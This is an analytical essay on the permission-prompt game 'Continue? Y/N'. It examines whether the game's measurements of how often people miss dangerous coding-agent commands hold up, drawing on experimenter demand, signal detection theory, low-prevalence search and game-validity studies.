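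People may also find it easier to agree on risk than on usefulness. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators who scored the same cases on a four-point scale gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's actions, but 49.6% for helpfulness. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and the first would be high if nearly all the actions were harmless. The gap still matters for overblocking, since a person may deny a harmless command just because it seems pointless.

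### What a warning does to the players

Volunteers in an experiment often try to work out what it is for. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called the cues they rely on "demand characteristics" and argued that many volunteers want to be a "good subject" who helps confirm the hypothesis. When Orne's team asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically replied "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" The team gave other volunteers 2,000 sheets of additions, and they were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they show how cooperative volunteers can be.

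*Continue? Y/N* gives players conflicting cues. Wauters announced it as a game about permission fatigue, so a good subject in Orne's sense would tire and start missing threats. But the game also tells players to look for threats and awards points for catching them. Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because people who notice what the researcher expects try especially hard to be honest.

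Researchers have since measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this for 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money or working for pay, with about 19,000 participants. They told some participants that they expected them to do more of something than usual, and told others that they expected them to do less. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When they instead told participants that doing more or less would be a favour to the researchers, the average gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations.

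At a miss rate of 34%, the standard deviation of a single answer is √(0.34 × 0.66), or about 0.47. A gap of 0.13 standard deviations would be about six percentage points, and a gap of 0.6 would be about 28.

Other experiments found even less of an effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. Knowing the hypothesis didn't change the results, and even paying people to respond as the researchers expected changed them only inconsistently. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested 2,254 people in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. Participants who were told the hypothesis believed it was the aim of the study, but they behaved no differently from the others.

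Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. On average, telling participants what researchers expected moved their answers 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 towards the hypothesis to a shift of 0.46 away from it. The small average therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect in a kind of task that nobody has tested.

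Experimenter demand effects also tend to be less of a threat to findings of a difference than to findings of no difference. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) strongly pressured participants on the two sides of well-known comparisons in opposite directions, as a dishonest researcher might. They couldn't eliminate or reverse any of the known differences, but in large online groups they could create small differences where there should have been none. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the effects probably have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

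These experiments mainly tested whether people change their behaviour to suit a researcher, so they are only partly reassuring for a permission game. A warning about threats can affect even players who don't care what Wauters hopes to find, because they learn from it what to look for and the score gives them a reason to look.

A closer comparison is *Phishing for the Truth*, in which 117 people managed 50 emails in a role-play. The researchers told only half of them that the study was about recognising phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people. The half who were told handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They had become better at telling phishing from real email, not just more suspicious of everything. If the same happens with permission prompts, the warning in *Continue? Y/N* lowered the miss rate and may also have lowered overblocking.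 The game's time limit makes this less likely, because its players didn't have the extra time that the warned participants in the email study used.

### What earned points

The first version of the scoring made denying commands the best strategy. One player reported a score of 6,711 "by just saying no to everything", more than double what a player later needed to reach the top 5%. After Wirbelwind announced the fix, KajMagnus reported being in the top 18% after denying everything that wasn't obviously safe at a glance. So a player could still do well by treating most unfamiliar commands as threats, although using a coding agent that way would be exhausting.

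Points also affect how sure a player needs to be before denying a command. Suppose the player thinks it has a probability p of being a threat. Approving a threat costs M points and denying a safe command costs B. Denying is then the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, or when

p > B / (M + B)

If a miss and an unnecessary refusal carry equal penalties, a player should approve a command with a 30% chance of being a threat. In real work, a miss can do far more harm than an unnecessary refusal. Turan's simulation penalizes letting through an action that should be blocked 50 times as heavily as stopping a safe one. With those penalties, a person should deny anything with more than about a 2% chance of being a threat. Wauters's posts don't give the game's point values, so readers can't work out its threshold from them. Some misses may have been sensible decisions to approve a doubtful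 command.

A time limit can also reward carelessness. Suppose a hasty player takes three seconds per command and gets 80% right, while a careful player takes six seconds and gets 95% right. Each right answer earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point and freezes the game for two seconds. In a minute, the hasty player answers about 17.6 commands on average and scores 10.6, while the careful player answers about 9.8 and scores 8.9.

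Some players ignored the intended task. The 7% who approved every prompt missed all their threats. If the headline miss rate of 33.7% is an average over runs, excluding these players would lower it to 28.7%. Players who denied everything also distort the average, by lowering it. Their exact share is unknown, but it is at most 14.4%, the share of players who caught every threat while blocking more than one in five safe commands. Excluding that whole group as well would raise the rate to 34.0%. The effects of the two groups may therefore roughly cancel out in the average, but neither group's results show much about how people read prompts.

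### Changing the rules during play

On the evening of 28 May, Wauters stopped giving the security badge to players who denied everything, so any data recorded before and after that change would come from two slightly different versions of the game.

Pooling runs from before and after a rule change can produce a figure that is true of neither period. Suppose players denied everything in 30% of 10,000 runs under the old rule and in 5% of 30,000 runs under the new one. The pooled share would be about 11%. Someone designing a permission system might mistake this for a natural tendency, when most of it came from a badge that no longer existed.

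Changes to individual commands can also distort the ranking. Suppose the early players missed each threat 20% of the time, the later ones missed each 40% of the time, and each group made half the runs. A command that appeared throughout would have a miss rate of 30%, while one that Wauters added halfway through would have a rate of 40%. The second would look harder to spot, even though the later players missed both equally often. Rewording a prompt causes the same problem if the analysis treats the old and new wording as one command.

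When several changes happen together, their separate effects are also hard to work out. Within about a minute, Wirbelwind announced both the new scoring and the charts comparing players. If fewer people denied everything that night, the new title might have put them off, or they might have started competing for a better place on the charts.

Wauters began recording the statistics late, on a date the August post doesn't give, so some or all of the data may come from after these changes. Storing a version number with every decision would let Wauters analyse each version separately and check whether the registry command ever had a different label while the game was recording players' answers.

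### Fatigue within a minute

Wauters's companion post says that fatigue "measurably set in within the 60-second session", while the full analysis on scalex.dev refers more cautiously to "some signs of degradation". Both claims rest on the graph that groups runs by how many commands the player completed, where misses fall at first and rise towards the end.

Learning could explain the early fall but not the later rise. Wauters plausibly suggests that the rise came from players rushing as the clock ran down. A player who makes an error early in the run loses points and a couple of seconds of play. In the last few seconds, the freeze hardly matters because there is almost no play left to lose. A player who answers the last prompt without reading it may be alert and trying to get one more point.

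The freeze can produce a rise in errors even if players don't change their behaviour. Suppose everyone takes 5.9 seconds per command, gets a third of them wrong throughout, and is frozen for two seconds after each error. Ten commands take 59 seconds without a freeze, so only players who get the first nine right have time for the tenth. They then get the tenth wrong a third of the time. A graph of the players who completed ten commands would show no errors until the last one, then a jump to 33%.

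This happens because a player's errors partly determine how many commands they complete. Sorting runs by that number selects players who made few errors early on, but an error on the final command doesn't change the fact that they completed it. In the same example, players who completed nine commands would have an error rate of 27% on the first eight and 35% on the ninth. For those who completed eight, the earlier and final rates would be almost equal, at about 55%. The freeze alone therefore might not explain a rise in every group, though real players vary in speed, which would change the pattern. Wauters mentions that errors reduce the number of commands completed but doesn't discuss how this affects the graph.

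Misses would also rise if harder threats tended to come later in the sequence of prompts. Neither post says whether the order was random.

It would also be unusual for approval fatigue to set in after only ten prompts in a minute. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer stays fully reliable for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews, depending on the version, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. Those numbers are assumptions, but under any of them an average run would end before fatigue began. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described a slower process. One had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were similar and "stopped caring". In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's August study, which found a decline over long coding sessions, is more relevant to this slower fatigue.

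The interviews support Wauters's argument that time pressure exists at work. One participant said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read nothing the agent produced and only tested the result. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which is not much slower than the game's average of one decision every six. But the first participant had stopped reading the agent's work, whereas a player under a time limit is still trying to answer correctly. A game with a 60-second limit may therefore be better for studying what people miss when they read too fast than what happens when they stop reading.

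### Separating the causes

A permission game would first need an agreed answer key. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three people labelled each sampled item independently before its final label was decided. The researchers dropped eight of the 251 items, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. Three experienced developers could follow the same procedure for the game, labelling every prompt before release. They would see the same log as the players but have no time limit. Some disputed prompts could be repaired instead of dropped. For example, `cat ~/.zshrc` would be a clear threat if the log had already shown that the file contained an access key.

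The game could randomly assign each player a version. Half would have a time limit and half wouldn't. Separately, half would receive a warning about threats, while the others would be asked to help the agent finish its work. The scoring could also vary, with equal penalties for both kinds of error in one version and a much larger penalty for misses in the other. This makes eight combinations, but every player contributes to all three comparisons. With 4,000 first-time players who each saw three or four threats, the margin of error for each comparison would be about two percentage points. The share of threats would have to stay the same in every version, because it affects how many of them players catch.

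Yan's experiment shows that a single researcher can run a comparison of this kind. Yan tested three permission systems with the same simulated agent, and measured both how much of the required work got done and how much overreach people blocked. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending approval, whereas the agent's reassuring messages in *Continue? Y/N* are part of the test. A team could vary those messages too.

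Measuring fatigue would require a different version of the game, without a clock or a freeze. Every player would answer the same number of prompts, perhaps 60, without knowing how many remained. Players would do most of their early learning in a short practice round, then get no more feedback until the end. If each threat appeared at a random point, researchers could compare how often players missed the same command when it came tenth and when it came fiftieth. Some players would get bored and leave, and they might be the ones whose attention was fading fastest. Losing them would make the decline look smaller than it was, so the researchers would have to report how many left and at which prompt.

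## How the share of dangerous commands changes what people catch

About three hours after Wirbelwind announced *Continue? Y/N* on Hacker News, a player called bspammer objected that in reality "99% of the time it should be a totally innocuous command". bspammer argued that if half the commands are dangerous, players know that what they're doing is dangerous and don't get fatigued. The next day, another player asked whether, in practice, an agent had ever tried to send anyone's packages to a random domain.

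The game's prevalence, the share of prompts that were threats, was about 34%. scalex.dev acknowledges that threats have so far been rare in day-to-day work, but a one-minute game can hardly reproduce that. At a prevalence of 1%, nine in ten runs of average length would contain no threats. Phishing researchers have the same difficulty. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* used equal numbers of fake and genuine messages because realistic proportions would have required each participant to judge far more emails. Yan's simulated day had a similarly high share of overreaching actions, at 39%.

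### How much suspicion is enough

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions like these, separates two reasons a player might approve a dangerous command. The player may be unable to tell it from a safe one, or may suspect it, but not strongly enough to deny it.

The theory assumes that every command arouses some amount of suspicion. Threats arouse more on average, but the amounts overlap, because some threats look innocent and some safe commands look alarming. In the simplest version, both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Psychologists call the distance between the two averages d′ ("d prime") and measure it in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the player can't tell threats from safe commands. At 1.5, the average threat arouses more suspicion than 93% of safe commands.

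The player also has a threshold, the level of suspicion above which they deny a command. A higher threshold means fewer overblocks and more misses, but d′ stays the same.

The best threshold depends on the prevalence and on what each error costs. Before reading a command, a player who knows the prevalence, p, can put the odds of a threat at p / (1 − p). Reading it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a threat is than a safe command to arouse that much suspicion. Denying is the better choice once this ratio exceeds

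β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong denial / cost of a wrong approval)

A person who follows this rule misses the following share of threats:

miss rate = Φ(ln β / d′ − d′ / 2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies the rule to an imaginary person with a d′ of 1.5, because Wauters published overblocking rates for only three safe commands, too few to calculate d′ for the real players.

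| Prevalence | Cost of a wrong approval | β | Threats missed | Safe commands denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Same as a wrong denial | 1.9 | 38% | 12% |
| 1% | Same as a wrong denial | 99 | 99% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 50 times a wrong denial | 2.0 | 38% | 11% |
| 34% | 50 times a wrong denial | 0.04 | 0.2% | 92% |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, missing 99% of threats is the best this person can do in the second row. Only ten of the 1,000 prompts are threats, so approving everything causes ten errors. Using the threshold from the first row would catch six of the threats but also stop about 115 safe commands, for a total of about 119 errors.

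Denying more commands becomes worthwhile if a wrong approval does 50 times as much harm as a wrong denial, the ratio Turan assumed. The miss rate then returns to 38%, the same as in the first row, but only about one denial in 20 stops a real threat. A miss rate measured at one prevalence therefore can't be applied to another without knowing the stakes in both settings. Players of *Continue? Y/N* risked only points and a couple of seconds' delay, while a developer who approves the wrong command may lose a database.

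The theory also changes bspammer's objection slightly. People who rarely meet a threat may miss more of them even when they aren't tired, because they have good reason to expect the next command to be safe.

We can roughly estimate real users' threshold for denying a command from their approval rate, which is 93% or 97% in Anthropic's figures. If their d′ were 1.5 and threats made up 1% of prompts, they would miss about half the threats at 93% approval and two-thirds at 97%. People also deny commands for reasons unrelated to danger, so the true miss rates could be higher.

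### Rare targets in the laboratory

Most experiments on prevalence involve searching pictures. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among images of other objects. When they cut the share of images containing a tool from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Under the formula, the miss rate should rise, though perhaps by more than it did. Someone who made both kinds of error 7% of the time at first, and considered them equally bad, should have missed about 53% of the tools at the lower share.

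*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. The most recent synthesis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ.

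That average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Most of the experiments also set low prevalence at 2% to 5%. Few went below 1%, though threats from coding agents may well be that rare. There are also exceptions, such as *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

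In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast cancer screening cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Because the cases were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference, but the radiologists may have been more careful in the later session because they knew it was a test.

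Haste, as well as a stricter threshold, could explain these misses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that people who seldom see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and that they catch many of their own misses if they can take back an answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. A coding agent's user may realise a mistake too late to correct it, because an approved command usually starts at once.

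Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50%, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that people read every prompt. Someone who approves half of all prompts unread, and misses 38% of the threats they do read, will miss 69% of all threats. Higher stakes can lower the threshold, but this person will still miss at least half the threats unless they read more of the prompts. A minute-long game gives players little time for their minds to wander.

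### Learning that threats are rare

People have to learn that targets are rare before they can adjust, and feedback is one way they learn it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people got feedback on whether each answer was right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. In some experiments where people sort items into two categories, they start putting doubtful cases in one category as clear examples of it become rarer. Similarly, a developer who rarely sees a dangerous command might start denying commands that are only slightly unusual. This is worth testing, because judging a command is arguably closer to sorting than to searching a picture, but the 93% and 97% approval rates suggest that it isn't what usually happens.

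*Continue? Y/N* corrects players immediately, and 34% of its commands are dangerous, so players learn that threats are common. Coding agents give much poorer feedback. If a developer approves a command that copies access keys to a stranger's server, the work may continue normally, and the developer may take that as further evidence that commands are safe.

People can also expect something to be rare because they have been told it is. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. The students received no feedback in the main part, but they knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

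Epping and colleagues also found that combining seven students' answers by majority vote slightly raised the miss rate at 10% prevalence. Voting helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. This would also apply to a company that asked several people to approve each command. If three independent players had voted on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved, the majority would have approved it about 71% of the time.

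### A phone game with very rare targets

Low prevalence is hard to study because each participant sees few targets, but a popular game can make up for that by having many players. In Airport Scanner, a phone game by Kedlin, players look for forbidden items in X-ray images of luggage. Like *Continue? Y/N*, it rewards speed. Players can swipe a bag along to earn bonus points, and they get feedback after every bag, according to *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information*.

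Kedlin shared anonymous data from the game with Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, then at Duke University. Players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. The analysis covered about 200 million bags, so even an item in one bag per thousand would have appeared about 200,000 times. Mitroff said the team had replicated the result several times as more data came in.

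In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. The curve fitted the data closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.92. However, the study compared different items, and some of the rare ones may also have been harder to see.

The study measured how rare particular items were, not how rare threats were in general. In the level of the game used for *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue*, about half the bags contained a forbidden item, drawn from 20 possibilities. Players therefore had good reason to stay alert, even though any one item appeared in only about 2.5% of bags. The Airport Scanner results don't directly address bspammer's point. If anything, they suggest a second problem, which is that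 people can overlook a rare kind of threat even while they are catching common ones.

Wauters could study that second problem without more players. If one command had appeared in 0.1% of the game's 409,000 decisions, players would have answered it about 409 times, enough to estimate its miss rate to within five percentage points.

### Rare attacks in email

Reading emails is more like reading commands than searching suitcases is, but the evidence on emails is less consistent. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. The sample was small, at 33 students according to Kaspersky, a security company. If Sawyer and Hancock divided the students equally between the three rates, the 11 in the 1% group faced only 33 attacks in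 total.

The master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Misses, thresholds and d′ didn't differ significantly between the groups. That doesn't rule out an effect, especially at 1%, where each person again sees very few attacks. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) did find an effect, but unlike in picture searches, low prevalence seemed to reduce people's ability to tell phishing from real email. Participants were close to guessing in all three experiments, so their ability had little room to fall.

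The difference matters for permission prompts. If rarity only raises the threshold, reminding people of the stakes could lower it again. But if rarity also lowers d′, the same reminder would make them deny more safe commands for every threat they caught.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which better automatic filters make the remaining attacks rarer, so people become worse at catching them. Whether this applies to coding agents depends on what else the filter removes. An email filter deletes attacks and leaves the genuine messages, but Claude Code's automatic mode also handles most safe commands, so the few prompts that reach the user could include a higher share of threats than before.

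A higher share of dangerous commands doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one version of Yan's experiment, people set rules in advance and the system asked them only about certain kinds of action. Someone who chose "ask" for every kind would have seen 13 prompts, seven of them (54%) for actions that overstepped the user's request. Yet people who set rules let through about 60% of the overstepping actions, compared with about 40% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. The two versions differed in other ways, and having just written the rules may have made people feel safer than they were.

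Researchers have had little success making people better at catching rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven methods, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only method that helped, and it also produced more false alarms. Rewarding people for finding rare targets can also weaken the low-prevalence effect, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

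Many airports project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The maker of a coding agent could similarly mix harmless fake threats into real work, but users would then have to spend time on fake prompts when many already find the real ones tiresome.

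### Which comparisons survive

Wauters defends the game on the grounds that it can still show which threats people miss more often than others. Signal detection theory supports this if rarity moves a single threshold that people apply to all commands, because the threats that arouse the least suspicion will then remain the hardest to catch.

But people may not apply the same threshold to every command. At work, almost every `npm run` command is harmless, so a familiar script name is good evidence that the next one will be too. A request to run `rm -rf /` is dangerous however rarely it appears. The p in the formula should be the share of threats among commands that look alike, which for `rm -rf /` is close to 100% both in the game and at work. Making threats rarer would then raise the miss rate much more for disguised commands than for openly destructive ones. The order would stay the same,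 but the gap would be wider than in the game.

Airport Scanner suggests that the ranking of threats by how often people miss them could change if some appeared much less often than others. In *Continue? Y/N*, the three disguised commands came up about 3,200 times each, close to the average of roughly 3,800 for all 37 threats, so their ranking did not reflect any large difference in frequency. In real work, some threats are probably far rarer than others. Detection rates for common and very rare items in Airport Scanner differed by 65 percentage points, while those for the best and worst of Wauters's four categories differ by only 23. If frequency matters even half as much for commands as for luggage, a threat that players found easy in the game could be among the most often missed at work because it rarely appears there.

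### One threat in a long session

To settle the question, a team could run the same game with the share of dangerous commands set at random for each player. Epping and colleagues have shown that this is possible on a public platform, DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They randomly assigned users to groups, and 290 users took part. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that counted towards the results. A third of the images shown came with feedback, and cancerous cells made up either 20% or 50% of those, depending on the group. People in the 20% groups missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Those in the 50% groups missed fewer but raised more false alarms. This difference came entirely from the images with feedback, since cancerous cells were equally rare for everyone in the images that counted.

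A study could use a permission game with 100 prompts per session and no time limit. One group would see one dangerous command, another five and a third 34. The 90th prompt would show every player a dangerous command drawn at random from the same pool, and any others would come earlier. The groups would differ only in the number of earlier dangerous commands, so comparing answers to the 90th prompt alone would show how those commands affected players' judgement. With 1,000 players in each group, the study could measure the difference between two groups to within about four percentage points.

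The team could use the overblocking rate on safe prompts and the miss rate on dangerous ones to calculate d′ and the threshold for each group. This would show whether rarity makes people less suspicious or less able to spot threats. Half the players could get feedback after each answer, and the other half only at the end. The team would need more people to check whether the ranking of commands changes. Estimating the miss rate for each of the 37 threats to within five percentage points would take about 14,000 sessions in the group that sees only one threat. Wauters's game attracted 40,000 runs, but each lasted a minute, and 100 prompts would take ten minutes at the same pace.

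Players in the one-threat group might also give up sooner, since so little would happen in their game. Even after a long wait, they would know that a game about permission prompts was likely to contain a dangerous one. The testers in Anthropic's August study, who were each shown a single planted prompt, had no particular reason to expect it.

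## How well games and role-play have predicted real behaviour

Some researchers have compared what people do in a game or role-play with what the same or similar people do in real life. How well the two match depends on the task and on what the researchers want the simulation to predict.

### Three kinds of prediction

A permission game could predict which developers will catch the most threats at work, which commands they will miss most often, or what share of all threats they will miss. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose three developers miss 10%, 20% and 30% of threats in a game, and 40%, 50% and 60% at work. The game ranks them correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of results is 1, but it underestimates each developer's miss rate by 30 percentage points. If they missed 30%, 20% and 10% at work instead, the game would predict the average correctly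 but rank the developers in reverse order.

*Continue? Y/N* encourages all three predictions. Its scores and titles rate how careful players are, its ranking of 37 threats suggests which commands are hardest to catch, and its headline gives the rate at which people fail.

### From a phone screen to the street

The best evidence that a game can predict real behaviour comes from Sea Hero Quest, a phone game that researchers designed to measure how well people navigate, partly in the hope of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease earlier. Players study a map, then steer a boat from memory to numbered buoys. About 2.5 million people took part. Researchers have checked the game's results against real-world behaviour, unlike the findings from Airport Scanner, which come from play alone.

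Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding*, asked people to play five levels of a navigation game on a tablet and then find their way around an unfamiliar neighbourhood on foot. They tested 30 people in London and 30 in Paris, mostly young students, and had usable data from 23 and 26 respectively. For the walking test, participants had up to a minute to memorise a map, then looked for three or four particular doors and gates in a set order. The experimenter's phone tracked the route, and walking a shorter distance per target counted as better performance.

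People who took shorter routes in the game also tended to take shorter routes in the street, with a correlation of 0.46 in London and 0.57 in Paris. If both sets of results follow bell curves, these correlations mean that the better player in a random pair would also be the better walker about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.14 in London or as high as 0.76 in Paris.

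The game seems to measure navigation and not just skill with a touchscreen. In the first level, players can see the target from the start and only have to learn to steer. Their results there had almost no correlation with how well they navigated on foot (0.06). In the hardest of the five levels, the correlation was 0.44. The hours participants spent on video games didn't predict how well they did in either setting.

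A second task in the same game predicted real behaviour less well. Players follow a winding river and then choose the direction of their starting point. In Paris, their scores had no significant correlation with how accurately they pointed back to the start of a real walk. The correlation was stronger in London, but only 19 people took that test. Coutrot and colleagues suggest that the game's version may have been too crude, since players chose between only three directions, and that streets and landmarks may have given walkers extra clues.

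A game's difficulty also affects how well it predicts real behaviour. Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults*, repeated the London test with 20 people aged 54 to 74. The game predicted how well they navigated on foot when the levels were of medium difficulty, but not when they were easy or hard. Levels that almost everyone finishes easily, or that almost no one can finish, can't separate good navigators from bad ones.

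These studies tested whether the game ranks people correctly. They couldn't test whether it gets the rates right, because a distance in pixels has no correct equivalent in metres. The closest they came was comparing men and women. Men did better by 0.89 standard deviations in the game and 0.59 in the street. The game may have exaggerated the gap, though both estimates are very uncertain.

One run of *Continue? Y/N* is a weak test of an individual player. Suppose each player's underlying miss rate at work matches their rate in the game, and two decisions by the same player correlate at 0.3. Because an average run includes only 3.4 threats, luck would still limit the correlation between a player's result and their miss rate at work to about 0.77. If decisions correlated at 0.1, it would be about 0.52. A manager who used a single run to decide which developers to trust with an agent would often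 choose the wrong ones.

### Somebody else's bank account

Security researchers often ask participants to play a role so that nobody has to risk a real password. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether playing a role changes how people behave. They recruited 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, and gave them simple online banking tasks. Nineteen logged in as an imaginary doctor, using a password the researchers supplied. Another 20 did the same, but their instructions added that the doctor cared about keeping the password safe. The other 28 used their own accounts.

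As the tasks went on, participants saw three increasingly obvious signs that the site might be fake. First, the padlock and other signs of a secure connection disappeared. Then the picture that the bank showed customers to prove its site was genuine disappeared too. Finally, a full-page warning replaced the password page. Everyone whose response the researchers could confirm ignored the missing padlock, and 58 of 60 ignored the missing picture. At the warning page, 22 of 35 role-players (63%) still entered the password, compared with 8 of 22 people using their own accounts (36%).

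The role-players were less careful than the people using their own accounts, but the evidence is weak. The groups were so small that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 52 percentage points. The difference between the people using their own accounts and the role-players who had no security reminder wasn't statistically significant. The reminder didn't seem to help. After the warning, 71% of the role-players who had read the reminder entered the password, compared with 56% of those who hadn't, though this difference could be chance.

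A simple explanation comes from an earlier study in which Whalen and Inkpen (2005) gave participants invented login and credit card details to use online. According to Schechter and colleagues, many didn't check whether a page was secure because "it was not their own data".

Even the people using their own accounts may have been less careful than they would have been at home. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argued that the study overestimated how often people ignore these signs in real life, because it failed to allow for the psychology of taking part in research. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt safe in a university building, or obliged to finish the tasks for their $25. But they also give reasons why the study may have underestimated how often people ignore the signs. Participants knew that someone was observing them, and a customer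 with a bill to pay has a stronger reason to log in than a volunteer looking up a date.

The experiment also shows that researchers can obtain consent and still study people who have something of their own at stake. The passwords only appeared to be in danger, because a program on the laptop kept the connection to the bank secure. Participants signed a form saying that they would be observed, but it did not say that the study was about passwords. The researchers explained the study fully afterwards. Three people refused to sign because of privacy concerns, so the study may have lost some of the most careful customers.

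In a more realistic study from the same period, Jagatic and colleagues sent students fake phishing emails without asking them first. When the message seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. Many of the students felt angry and violated when they found out.

### Browser warnings in the laboratory and at home

Browser warnings are a closer parallel to permission prompts, because they interrupt people who are trying to do something else and then let them carry on. A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the owner may have set up the site badly. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people bypass.

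In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) reviewed the laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, Sunshine and colleagues (2009) showed certificate warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a more representative sample. Akhawe and Felt then measured how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013, using records from Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage data with the browsers' makers.

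| Study | Setting | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in another browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine and colleagues | Laboratory, bank website | 55% | 90% (Internet Explorer 7) |
| Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | Laboratory, bank website | 80% | 72% (Internet Explorer 7) |
| Akhawe and Felt | Ordinary browsing, all websites | 33% | 70% (Chrome) |

The two laboratory studies differed in how the warnings compared, as well as in the rates. Firefox's warning was far more effective than Internet Explorer's in the original study but slightly less effective in the replication. Comparisons between conditions are supposed to hold even in an artificial setting, but this one did not hold in a second laboratory. Chance may explain part of the reversal, since the original study divided its 100 participants between several warnings. The replication also used a slightly newer version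 of Firefox. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found that 46% of their participants had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task, and concluded that both studies had inflated the rates.

The figures from ordinary browsing support that conclusion. People bypassed 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings and only 7% to 23% of warnings about phishing and malware. Nearly all of the phishing and malware warnings were correct, so their bypass rates are close to miss rates. The certificate figure is harder to interpret because many of those warnings were false alarms, which people may have been right to dismiss. Firefox had also changed the wording of its certificate warning since the laboratory studies, which could account for some of the improvement.

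People heeded five of the six types of warning more often than not, but the exception, Chrome's certificate warning, made up 16.7 million of the 25.4 million warnings. Multiplying each type's bypass rate by its number of warnings suggests that people bypassed roughly half of all the warnings they saw. Counting by type therefore makes people look more careful than counting individual warnings does.

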